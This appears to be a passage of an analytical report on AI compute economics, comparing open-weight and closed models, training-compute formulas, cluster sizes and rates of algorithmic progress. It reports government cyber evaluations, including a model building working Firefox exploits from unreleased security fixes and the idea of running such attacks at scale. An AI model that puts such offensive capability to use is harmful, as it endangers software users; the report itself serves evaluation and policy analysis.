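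The most likely explanation for the difference is that developers of open-weight models train more heavily on material that resembles the public tests, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. Their models would then do better on those tests than on unfamiliar work. Another possible reason is that testers often keep private questions secret by running open-weight models through outside hosting companies instead of the developer's own service, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. The private benchmarks also included most of the comparison's reasoning tests, which may be harder for open-weight models. But a buyer with unusual tasks should expect a lag nearer to the private results than to the public ones.

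Cybersecurity is one of the few fields in which government testers have measured the gap between open-weight and closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months before.

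AISI also tested models on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI has fewer tests of this kind and treats the result as weaker evidence. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not tune its setup to get the best out of them.

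Later results are near the top of AISI's range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models."

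It is unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI's figure for models from 2025 was six to ten months, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. The comparison across 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four.

If progress speeds up, a lag that stays constant in months can become a larger gap in capability. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The top score in April was about 159. That rise of 15 points in about seven months is nearly twice the earlier rate, so a four-month lag now means a larger capability gap than it did a year ago.

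How much the lag matters also depends on the work. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 scored 93.5% on graduate-level science questions, slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5's 92.6%. On a broader set of very hard questions, without tools, K3 scored 43.5% and Fable 5 scored 53.3%. Open-weight models place lower in rankings based on everyday use. On Agent Arena, which is based on the outcomes of people's real sessions with AI agents, K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall, 问舟 reports.

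All of these studies compare publicly available models. Developers have their best models for some time before releasing them, and Raschka points out that they may have reached the same scores earlier in private. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it in April 2025, nearly four months later. A delay like that would roughly double the four-month lag that Epoch AI found if open-weight models were compared with the best model in existence, released or not.

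### What a larger cluster adds to the same model

Once a cluster can run a model well, more chips don't make the model more capable, and they barely speed up a single line of reasoning. The owner can use the extra chips to run more tasks at once, make more attempts at each task, or let each attempt run longer.

When work divides into many separate tasks, its speed rises roughly in proportion to the number of chips. An owner with ten times the chips can check a million documents in about a tenth of the time.

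Repeated attempts are useful when the model sometimes succeeds and the owner can recognise a success. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give more than 99%. If the chance per attempt is one in a million, 500 attempts give only about a 0.05% chance. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the benefit of more attempts usually tapers off sooner than it would if they were independent.

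The owner also has to find the successful attempt among the failures. This is easy when software can check each attempt, as with a computer program that has tests or a formal mathematical proof. It is much harder for a business plan or a legal opinion, because someone has to read all the attempts and may pick the wrong one.

An attack on software either works or fails, so its success is easy to check. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and used them to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. An owner of a large cluster could repeat that kind of work against many programs at once.

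Longer attempts help mainly while the model is still making progress. According to vLLM, low scores in tests of K3 come more often from answers cut off by the length limit than from wrong answers, so it advises testers to raise the limit. A higher limit doesn't improve answers that the model already finishes within the current one.

On AISI's simulated network attack, extra computation stopped helping GLM-5.2 well before the end. With up to 100 million tokens per run, the model kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. At K3's batched speed, a cluster of 1,000 H100e could process about 700 100-million-token runs a day, and a cluster of a million H100e about 700,000. With that many runs, the model would probably get past the obstacle if it has even a small chance of doing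 so on each run, but every run would stall there if it has none.

Extra inference also does little to close the gap with closed models, because their users can use more of it too. When AISI raised the token limit on its short tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million, the open-weight models still matched the same closed models. To improve the model itself, a cluster's owner has to wait for a better release, train an existing open-weight model further, or train a new one.

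## What a cluster can train from scratch

To train a model from scratch, a cluster has to do all the arithmetic that turns random weights into useful ones. Two formulas show whether it can, one for the compute the model needs and one for the compute the cluster supplies in a given time.

### The compute a model needs

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. The training tokens are the tokens in the training text, counted each time the model trains on them.

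The 6 combines two steps of training. Predicting the next token takes 2 FLOP for each weight, as in inference. The software then works backwards through the network to find how much each weight contributed to the error. This takes about 4 FLOP for each weight, twice as many as prediction, because at every layer the software calculates both the corrections to that layer's weights and the error to pass back to the previous layer.

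When estimating the training compute of a mixture-of-experts model, only the weights used for each token are counted. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so each trillion tokens of training would take 6 × 104 billion × 1 trillion, or about 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

The formula can also be used to calculate the number of training tokens from a model's compute and size. Epoch AI puts the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta released in 2024, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which corresponds to 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta could have used the same compute to train a model half the size on twice as much text. The formula doesn't show which model would be better, and a developer who chooses the wrong balance of size and text wastes some of the cluster's compute.

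It is also an approximation that leaves out some of the arithmetic for long texts and fits reinforcement learning badly. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and the software adjusts the weights according to how well each attempt did. Generating the attempts takes compute even when they lead to no change in the weights.

### The compute a cluster supplies

compute supplied = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

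An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16 bits, half the 8-bit speed that defines an H100e. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips wait for data from memory, for results from other chips and for restarts after faults. At 40% utilisation, a 90-day run (about 7.8 million seconds) gives:

10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP per chip

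The table multiplies this by the size of each example cluster. The models in the last column come from Epoch AI's list of estimates, which runs to September 2025.

| Example cluster (H100e) | Compute in 90 days (FLOP) | Models with similar training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 × 10^22 | ChatGLM3-6B (2023) |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 (2024), Kimi K2 (2025) |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10^25 | Grok-2 (2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) |
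| 100,000 | 3 × 10^26 | Grok 3 (2025) |
| 1,000,000 | 3 × 10^27 | None on the list |

The smallest cluster could train a model that is small by current standards, with 6 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens. In 98 days, an owner of 1,000 H100e (about $32 million) could match the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. The resulting model could well be better than DeepSeek-V3 because training methods have improved since 2024.

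GPT-4's training run is a rough check on the formula. According to leaked data described in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained the model on about 25,000 older Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100, so this was equivalent to about 8,300 H100s. At 40% utilisation, the run would have used about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25, which implies a utilisation closer to 30%. Epoch AI also worked from the hardware and the length of the run, so the two figures are not independent.

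### How precision, utilisation and time change the result

Training at 8 bits instead of 16 doubles a chip's peak speed, but the real gain is usually smaller because developers keep some sensitive calculations at higher precision to stop rounding errors from building up. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the move to lower-precision formats brought an eightfold improvement over ten years.

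Utilisation can easily be lower than 40%. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15% to 35% for the main part of training on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. An owner who plans a lot of reinforcement learning should therefore expect fewer useful FLOP from the same hardware.

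Time is the easiest of these to change, and compute is proportional to it. The last row of the next table uses 8.6 months, Epoch AI's estimate of the longest run that makes economic sense.

| Assumptions | 1,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 20% utilisation, 90 days | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 16-bit, 40% utilisation, 90 days | 3.1 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
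| 8-bit, 40% utilisation, 90 days | 6.2 × 10^24 | 6.2 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^26 |
| 8-bit, 40% utilisation, 8.6 months | 1.8 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^27 |

The best case is about twelve times the worst, and the example clusters differ in size by roughly a factor of ten. A skilled owner with a long training run could therefore get as much out of 10,000 H100e as an unskilled owner gets out of 100,000 in 90 days.

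### How large frontier runs are

The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how long each cluster would need for that amount of compute and three others, at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation.

| Example cluster (H100e) | DeepSeek-V3 (3.4 × 10^24) | GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) | Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) | A run of 10^27 |
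|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17 years | 100 years | 2,500 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 98 days | 20 months | 40 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 10 days | 2 months | 4 years | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 1 day | 6 days | 5 months | 9.5 months |
| 1,000,000 | 2 hours | 15 hours | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |

The shortest times are theoretical, because an owner can't usefully spread a small run over a million chips. Each training step needs the weights from the step before.

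Grok 4's run would use about 350 million H100 hours. At $1.50 an hour, the bottom of Denain and Wu's range, those hours would cost about $520 million, close to Epoch AI's figure of $500 million for the run. Buying 100,000 H100e costs about $3.2 billion, but the owner can keep using the chips after the five months.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably took more compute than Grok 4. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). They were Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. An OpenAI research vice president said the company used them for pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from text (吕, *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, 2026). Any later training would have taken additional compute.

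At about 2.5 H100e per chip, 100,000 of these chips are equivalent to 250,000 H100e. In 90 days, they could supply:

- 4 × 10^26 FLOP at 16 bits and 20% utilisation
- 8 × 10^26 FLOP at 16 bits and 40% utilisation
- 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP at 8 bits and 40% utilisation

A figure near 10^27 is therefore plausible, but it depends on a guess about how long the run lasted and is not an Epoch AI estimate. In late September 2026, almost three weeks after Astra's release, Epoch AI's overview of its findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. That may only be because Epoch AI had not yet estimated a figure for Astra.

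### How uncertain the estimates are

Most developers of closed models don't publish their training compute, so estimates for frontier models can be wrong by a large factor. Epoch AI expects its "Confident" estimates to be within a factor of 3 of the truth, its "Likely" ones within a factor of 10, and its "Speculative" ones within a factor of 30.

Where possible, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute by multiplying parameters by tokens, or chips by time. When a developer publishes none of these, Epoch AI may instead estimate compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. In Epoch AI's test on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, it gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

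Epoch AI has also revised individual figures a good deal. It put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in one list and at 2.1 × 10^26 in a later one, more than three times as much. Its figure for Grok 3 fell from 4.6 × 10^26 to 3.5 × 10^26.

If the estimate of Grok 4's training compute is off by a factor of 3 in either direction, a cluster of 1,000 H100e would need between 13 and 120 years to match it, and a cluster of 10,000 H100e would need between 16 months and 12 years. Both are too long even at the low end. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would need between seven weeks and 14 months, so its owner can't tell from the published figures whether matching Grok 4's compute would be routine or barely feasible.

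### How fast the frontier moves

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. If a buyer orders a cluster to match today's largest training run, the largest run may be several times bigger by the time the chips are working.

Epoch AI has also split the growth in training compute since 2018 into its causes. Each year, chips became about 1.4 times as fast, developers used about 1.7 times as many of them, and runs lasted about 1.5 times as long. The increase in the number of chips contributed the most, around 40% of the total.

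In September 2024, the largest AI data centre in the world was xAI's Colossus 1, with about 100,000 H100e. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since then. The fourth example cluster would have matched the largest site two years ago, but it is now less than a tenth the size of Colossus 2.

Growth may have slowed, at least for the largest runs. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. Astra probably used less than that, though one model is weak evidence about a trend. OpenAI is also still expanding. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote of plans to bring 400,000 chips online for Astra's successor. If they are the same kind of chip, they equal about a million H100e, and running them all for 90 days would supply 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

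### Why a small cluster can't just run for longer

In theory, an owner of 10,000 H100e could match Grok 4's training compute by running the cluster for four years. But the model would be badly out of date by the time it was finished, and the owner could start later and have a better one by the same date.

Suppose an owner wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives the chips more time to work, but starting later lets the owner use better training methods and newer chips. Compute grows only in proportion to the length of the run, while methods and chips improve by a roughly constant factor each year, so beyond a certain run length, the owner would get a better model by starting later.

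If methods and chips together improve by a factor of *g* a year, and the owner settles both at the start, the value of a run lasting *L* years is proportional to:

*L* × *g*^(−*L*)

This is highest when *L* = 1 ÷ ln *g*. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, and that chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.35 each year. Multiplying 3 by 1.35 gives *g* ≈ 4.05, so the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in both rates, Epoch AI puts the limit between 6.1 and 14.2 months.

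Someone who already owns chips benefits from better ones only by buying again. If they keep the same chips, only algorithms improve, so *g* is 3 and the best training length rises to about 11 months. If algorithms kept improving at that rate, the owner of 10,000 H100e would do better to wait about three years and then train for 11 months than to train for all four years. The shorter run would provide nearly seven times as much effective compute.

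The calculation is simplified. It treats progress as smooth, when it may come in jumps. Developers can also add new chips during a run, as Epoch AI points out, and change some methods, such as the mix of training text. Changing the network's basic structure without starting again is much harder. These complications could move the limit by some months, but they would hardly make a run of several years worthwhile.

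Most training runs are still shorter than the limit. GPT-4's took 90 to 100 days. In a sample of 38 frontier language models released since 2020, Epoch AI found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year. At that pace, runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Once runs reach the limit, developers will have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

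The limit sets a minimum cluster size. To match Grok 4's compute in 8.6 months, at 16 bits and 40% utilisation, an owner needs about 55,000 H100e, costing around $1.8 billion. A run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 110,000 H100e. Training at 8 bits could cut both chip counts by up to half.

### Experiments before the final run

These minimum sizes cover only the final training run, which produces the model a developer releases. Before that run, developers run many smaller experiments to find out which designs and data work. They also use chips to generate training data and to train models they never release.

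Denain and Wu estimated the share of spending on research and development (R&D) compute that went to final training runs at three companies. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2024. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the FLOP used to train each model, the likely utilisation and the price of a chip-hour. The last column of the table converts each share into days of a cluster's year.

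| Developer | R&D compute spending over a year | Share spent on final runs | Equivalent days of a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 35 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 45 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 82 |

All three companies spent most of their R&D compute on work other than final training runs, even though OpenAI's budget was more than 20 times as large as either of the others. The exact shares spent on final runs are less certain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on the cost of one video model, which Denain and Wu estimated at between $5 million and $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers rented computing but not its own equipment, so its true share may be lower.

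These are also shares of spending. Because a final run usually keeps chips busier than experiments do, final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

Still, the share of computing time that goes to final runs affects what a cluster can be expected to produce. A 90-day final run takes a quarter of a cluster's year, slightly more than MiniMax's share and over twice OpenAI's. The final run for a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take 98 days on 1,000 H100e used full-time. It would take nearly three years if the owner divided the cluster's time as OpenAI does, or about 14 months with MiniMax's division.

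A frontier developer would need many more chips. To complete one training run the size of Grok 4's each year, it would need about 175,000 H100e for R&D if it divided its R&D compute in the same proportions as MiniMax, or about 410,000 if it used OpenAI's proportions. A yearly run of 10^27 FLOP would take twice as many. The developer would also need chips to serve customers.

This competition for chips helps explain why a developer seldom uses all of them for one training run. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a 10^27 FLOP run would need at least 200,000 GPUs, and probably more. OpenAI had around 500,000 at the time. He thought tying up about half of them for three months would be "pretty irresponsible" because the company needed them to run experiments and serve users.

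*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. At that rate, Anthropic spends more in a year than the $32 billion price of the largest example cluster.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

A smaller final training run can follow a larger research effort. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the stronger GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI's yearly spending on R&D compute was meanwhile on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion.

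Epoch AI attributes this to a change in post-training, the training that follows a model's pretraining on text. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then they found ways to use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason through problems. With these methods, a developer could cut pretraining about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer who once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training.

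OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the post-training data to do so, and was under pressure from competitors such as Anthropic. OpenAI therefore used a smaller model and focused on post-training.

Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. Expanding post-training took little compute while it was a small part of the total, but Epoch expected it to soon need as much as pretraining. Its September 2025 article predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. As predicted, Astra was OpenAI's largest training run so far.

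The GPT-5 case also shows that final-run compute is a poor way to rank models released at different times. The figure can leave out a lot of the work behind a model, too. For example, if a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the large model's training compute should count towards the smaller model's total.

How much compute a buyer needs depends heavily on how many of the experiments it has to repeat. A company behind the frontier can learn from published research, rumours and the behaviour of leading models, so it should be able to spend a larger share of its compute on final runs. MiniMax's share fits this idea, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. With only three companies and wide margins of error, Denain and Wu could not tell how much compute a follower saves.

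## How better algorithms change what a small cluster can reach

The compute needed for a given capability falls every year as developers find better network designs, training methods and data. A cluster far too small to match Grok 4 today could therefore do it later with the same chips. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from about twofold to sixtyfold. With 1,000 H100e, the wait would be seven years at the slowest rate and little more than one year at the fastest.

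### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given score. Researchers compare an older method with a newer one:

efficiency gain = compute the older method needs ÷ compute the newer method needs for the same score

A newer method that needs 10^23 FLOP for the same result as an older one that needed 10^24 is ten times as efficient. Measured gains in "algorithmic efficiency" usually include better training data as well as better algorithms, so the name is slightly misleading.

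The cleanest test is to train models with both old and new methods, but this is expensive at large scale, so most estimates come from existing models. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) related the text-prediction skill of 231 models to their size, training data and release date. They counted improvement in later models, at the same size and amount of data, as algorithmic progress. On this measure, the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, roughly a threefold fall each year. Epoch AI's summary of the paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold fall each year.

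A recalculation with newer data kept the threefold estimate but widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, one of the paper's authors. Few developers publish their training compute, and few benchmarks stay useful for long. The statistical model also wrongly assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the estimated rate up to nine times slower.

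Estimates that include newer models tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale, and its main method gives about sixfold a year. Anson Ho's own best guess, which also counts post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

The highest estimates come from studying how quickly followers reach a score that someone else has already reached, which is the relevant case for a small cluster. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measured how fast the smallest training run to reach each of several scores shrank between 2023 and 2025. The median reduction was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by Scher's judgement was almost 60-fold. Both figures are imprecise because the results for individual scores range from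 twofold to 30,000-fold and each uses only a handful of models.

Scher's figures may also be too high, because developers may tune newer models to the tests and reasoning models move some of the compute from training to inference. A critic who raised these points in the discussion of Scher's analysis still thought threefold was too low for catching up.

### How long 1,000 H100e would take to match Grok 4

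Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and 1,000 H100e can supply about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. The requirement would have to shrink by a factor of 161. At threefold a year, that takes:

ln 161 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.6 years

The cluster would reach that point in early 2030, counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025. If frontier training compute grew fivefold a year until then, the largest run would use about 1,700 times as much compute as Grok 4's.

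| Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait | When 1,000 H100e could match Grok 4 | Largest run by then, at fivefold growth (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 7.3 years | Late 2032 | 7 × 10^31 |
| 3-fold | 4.6 years | Early 2030 | 9 × 10^29 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 years | Mid-2028 | 5 × 10^28 |
| 10-fold | 2.2 years | Late 2027 | 2 × 10^28 |
| 16-fold | 1.8 years | Mid-2027 | 1 × 10^28 |
| 60-fold | 1.2 years | Late 2026 | 4 × 10^27 |

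The largest numbers in the last column are not realistic forecasts. A 90-day run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 280 million H100e, 14 times as many as chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Growth will probably slow well before 2030. But even if the largest run only doubled in size each year, it would be about 25 times the size of Grok 4's by early 2030.

Frontier developers use the better methods too. If efficiency improves threefold a year and their compute grows fivefold a year, they advance as if their compute alone grew 15-fold a year, while an owner who keeps the same cluster advances as if its compute grew only threefold. On these assumptions, an owner of 1,000 H100e was about 1.9 years behind the frontier in July 2025 and would be 4.6 years behind in early 2030.

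Buying later helps because chips improve too. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Someone who waited and then spent $32 million on new chips could match Grok 4 after about 3.4 years instead of 4.6.

Grok 4 may also have used more compute than its capability required. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month later and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. If the compute requirement starts at 10^26 FLOP and falls by a factor of three each year, the wait for a small cluster drops to 3.2 years.

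### Whether small training runs get the full gain

A single yearly rate of algorithmic progress may not apply to training runs of every size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without particular improvements. Most of the improvements made training less than twice as efficient. Together they gave a 7.9-fold gain, while multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold.

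The switch from older LSTM networks to transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, mattered more as runs got larger. Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at reaching an easy text-prediction target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one, which takes more compute.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues extended this trend to a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that size, the switch to transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text multiplies that by 3.7, and the other improvements multiply it by another 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over a decade might be only 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware.

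The paper concludes that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with large budgets, but its small runs are far smaller than any a cluster's owner would plan. A single H100 does 10^16 FLOP in about 25 seconds at 40% utilisation, and 16 H100s would finish the 2023-sized run in just over three weeks. Even the smallest example cluster could get most of the gains the paper describes.

The finding matters more for future improvements. If the next big improvement helps only above 10^26 FLOP, an owner of 1,000 H100e will get little from it, however fast the average estimate rises.

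The evidence for this dependence on scale is thin. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the 352-fold figure comes from extrapolating the LSTM results by about five orders of magnitude. The study stops at 2023 and doesn't test better data or reinforcement learning. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had looked for a similar effect in their own data and judged it negligible.

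*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests another explanation. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. If so, researchers with small budgets might find more improvements that suit small runs.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold. This figure overstates what a newcomer could do alone, because the most efficient model, Nvidia's Minitron 4B, is a cut-down version of a larger model whose training compute isn't counted.

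Mertens and colleagues found that training compute explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Their compute estimate for GPT-4.5 was about 19 times Epoch AI's, but compute remained the main factor when they left out such estimates. They found that some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others at making smaller models. Many of the best methods are therefore probably secret, and a buyer can't count on getting the average yearly gain.

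Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found less change over time. They used models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best scores developers reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to older models also held for newer ones. Mathematical reasoning was the clear exception, with scores rising steadily at the same compute. A small cluster may therefore catch up much sooner in mathematics than in other fields.

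### Wider access and a moving frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of falling training costs. More people can afford to train a model of a given quality (the access effect), and everyone can train a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

Training an image classifier to identify 93% of pictures correctly in a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Many more people could then afford to train one, but a laboratory that still had $1,000 to spend could use the same advances to train a better classifier.

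In the threefold example, the access effect lets the owner of 1,000 H100e train a model as capable as Grok 4 in early 2030. By then, the performance effect will have given owners of much larger clusters several years of newer capabilities. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to also appear first at the largest developers and spread later. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that clusters too small for governments to monitor could eventually train models with such capabilities.

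The leaders' advantage shrinks on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model adds almost nothing. In direct competition, such as trading or a lawsuit, the side with even a slightly better model may win most of the reward. Leaders can also widen their advantage by raising their spending faster than others or keeping their methods secret.

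### The "Meek Models" argument

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that cheap "meek" models will eventually come close to the best ones, even if the leaders' spending keeps growing exponentially. Their argument rests on a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

*C* is training compute, adjusted for better algorithms. The 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. Ten times as much compute cuts the rest by only about 30%, so each further improvement takes much more compute than the last.

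In one analysis, one developer always spends $1,000, while a leader starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. For both, algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year and hardware improves 1.4-fold. Under these assumptions, the gap in loss between their models peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years and falls to about 0.09 after ten, although the leader is by then spending more than 300,000 times as much.

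In the threefold example, the largest run grows from 161 times the compute of 1,000 H100e in July 2025 to about 280,000 times in early 2030. The small cluster's owner falls further behind in years over that period, but the gap in loss, by the same formula, shrinks from about 0.09 to about 0.07.

Whether that counts as catching up depends on what a loss gap means in practice. At a gap of 0.07, the models would still be easy to tell apart. By a test in the paper, an ideal observer who saw both models' predictions would need only about 40 tokens of text to tell which was better.

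The argument also assumes that small and large developers gain equally from better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which all three authors later co-wrote, casts doubt on this assumption.

Evidence for convergence is mixed. The paper found that models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens quickly closed in on the best models on MMLU-Pro. But this price comparison shows what customers can buy cheaply, and a large developer may have trained the cheap models. The paper calls its evidence on training "inconclusive". When it compared models by size, the gap seemed constant or growing.

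Later developments don't show the gap closing either. Reasoning models have raised the frontier on Epoch AI's capabilities index more than twice as fast as non-reasoning models have, and open-weight models have stayed several months behind that frontier.

A likely reason, which the paper itself points to, is that its formula describes models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text, where the useful things left to learn gradually run out. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data let models learn other skills, and the paper says it is unclear whether its result holds for those methods.

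### When a small difference decides the outcome

A slight difference in reliability can matter a great deal on a long task. If a model completes each step with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing *n* steps is:

*p*^*n*

A model that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, while one that gets 99.5% right completes it 61% of the time. For a 500-step task, the rates are 0.7% and 8%. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson modeled multi-step tasks and found that leaders keep an advantage longer when tasks have more steps.

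METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that the best models complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites METR's measurements, which show that this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, a model a year behind the frontier can handle tasks only about a seventh as long.

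Contests add another difficulty, because an opponent can look for situations that the weaker model handles badly. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson accept that a competitor with exponentially growing compute might keep pulling ahead there, at least until it approaches perfect play. Their case for models with limited compute is therefore strongest for short, well-defined jobs, such as sorting documents, and weakest for work such as the 32-step network attack on which GLM-5.2 stalled.

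### What DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known example of a capable model from a fairly small cluster. DeepSeek's technical report, published in December 2024, says that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or about 57 days. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour:

2.788 million × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

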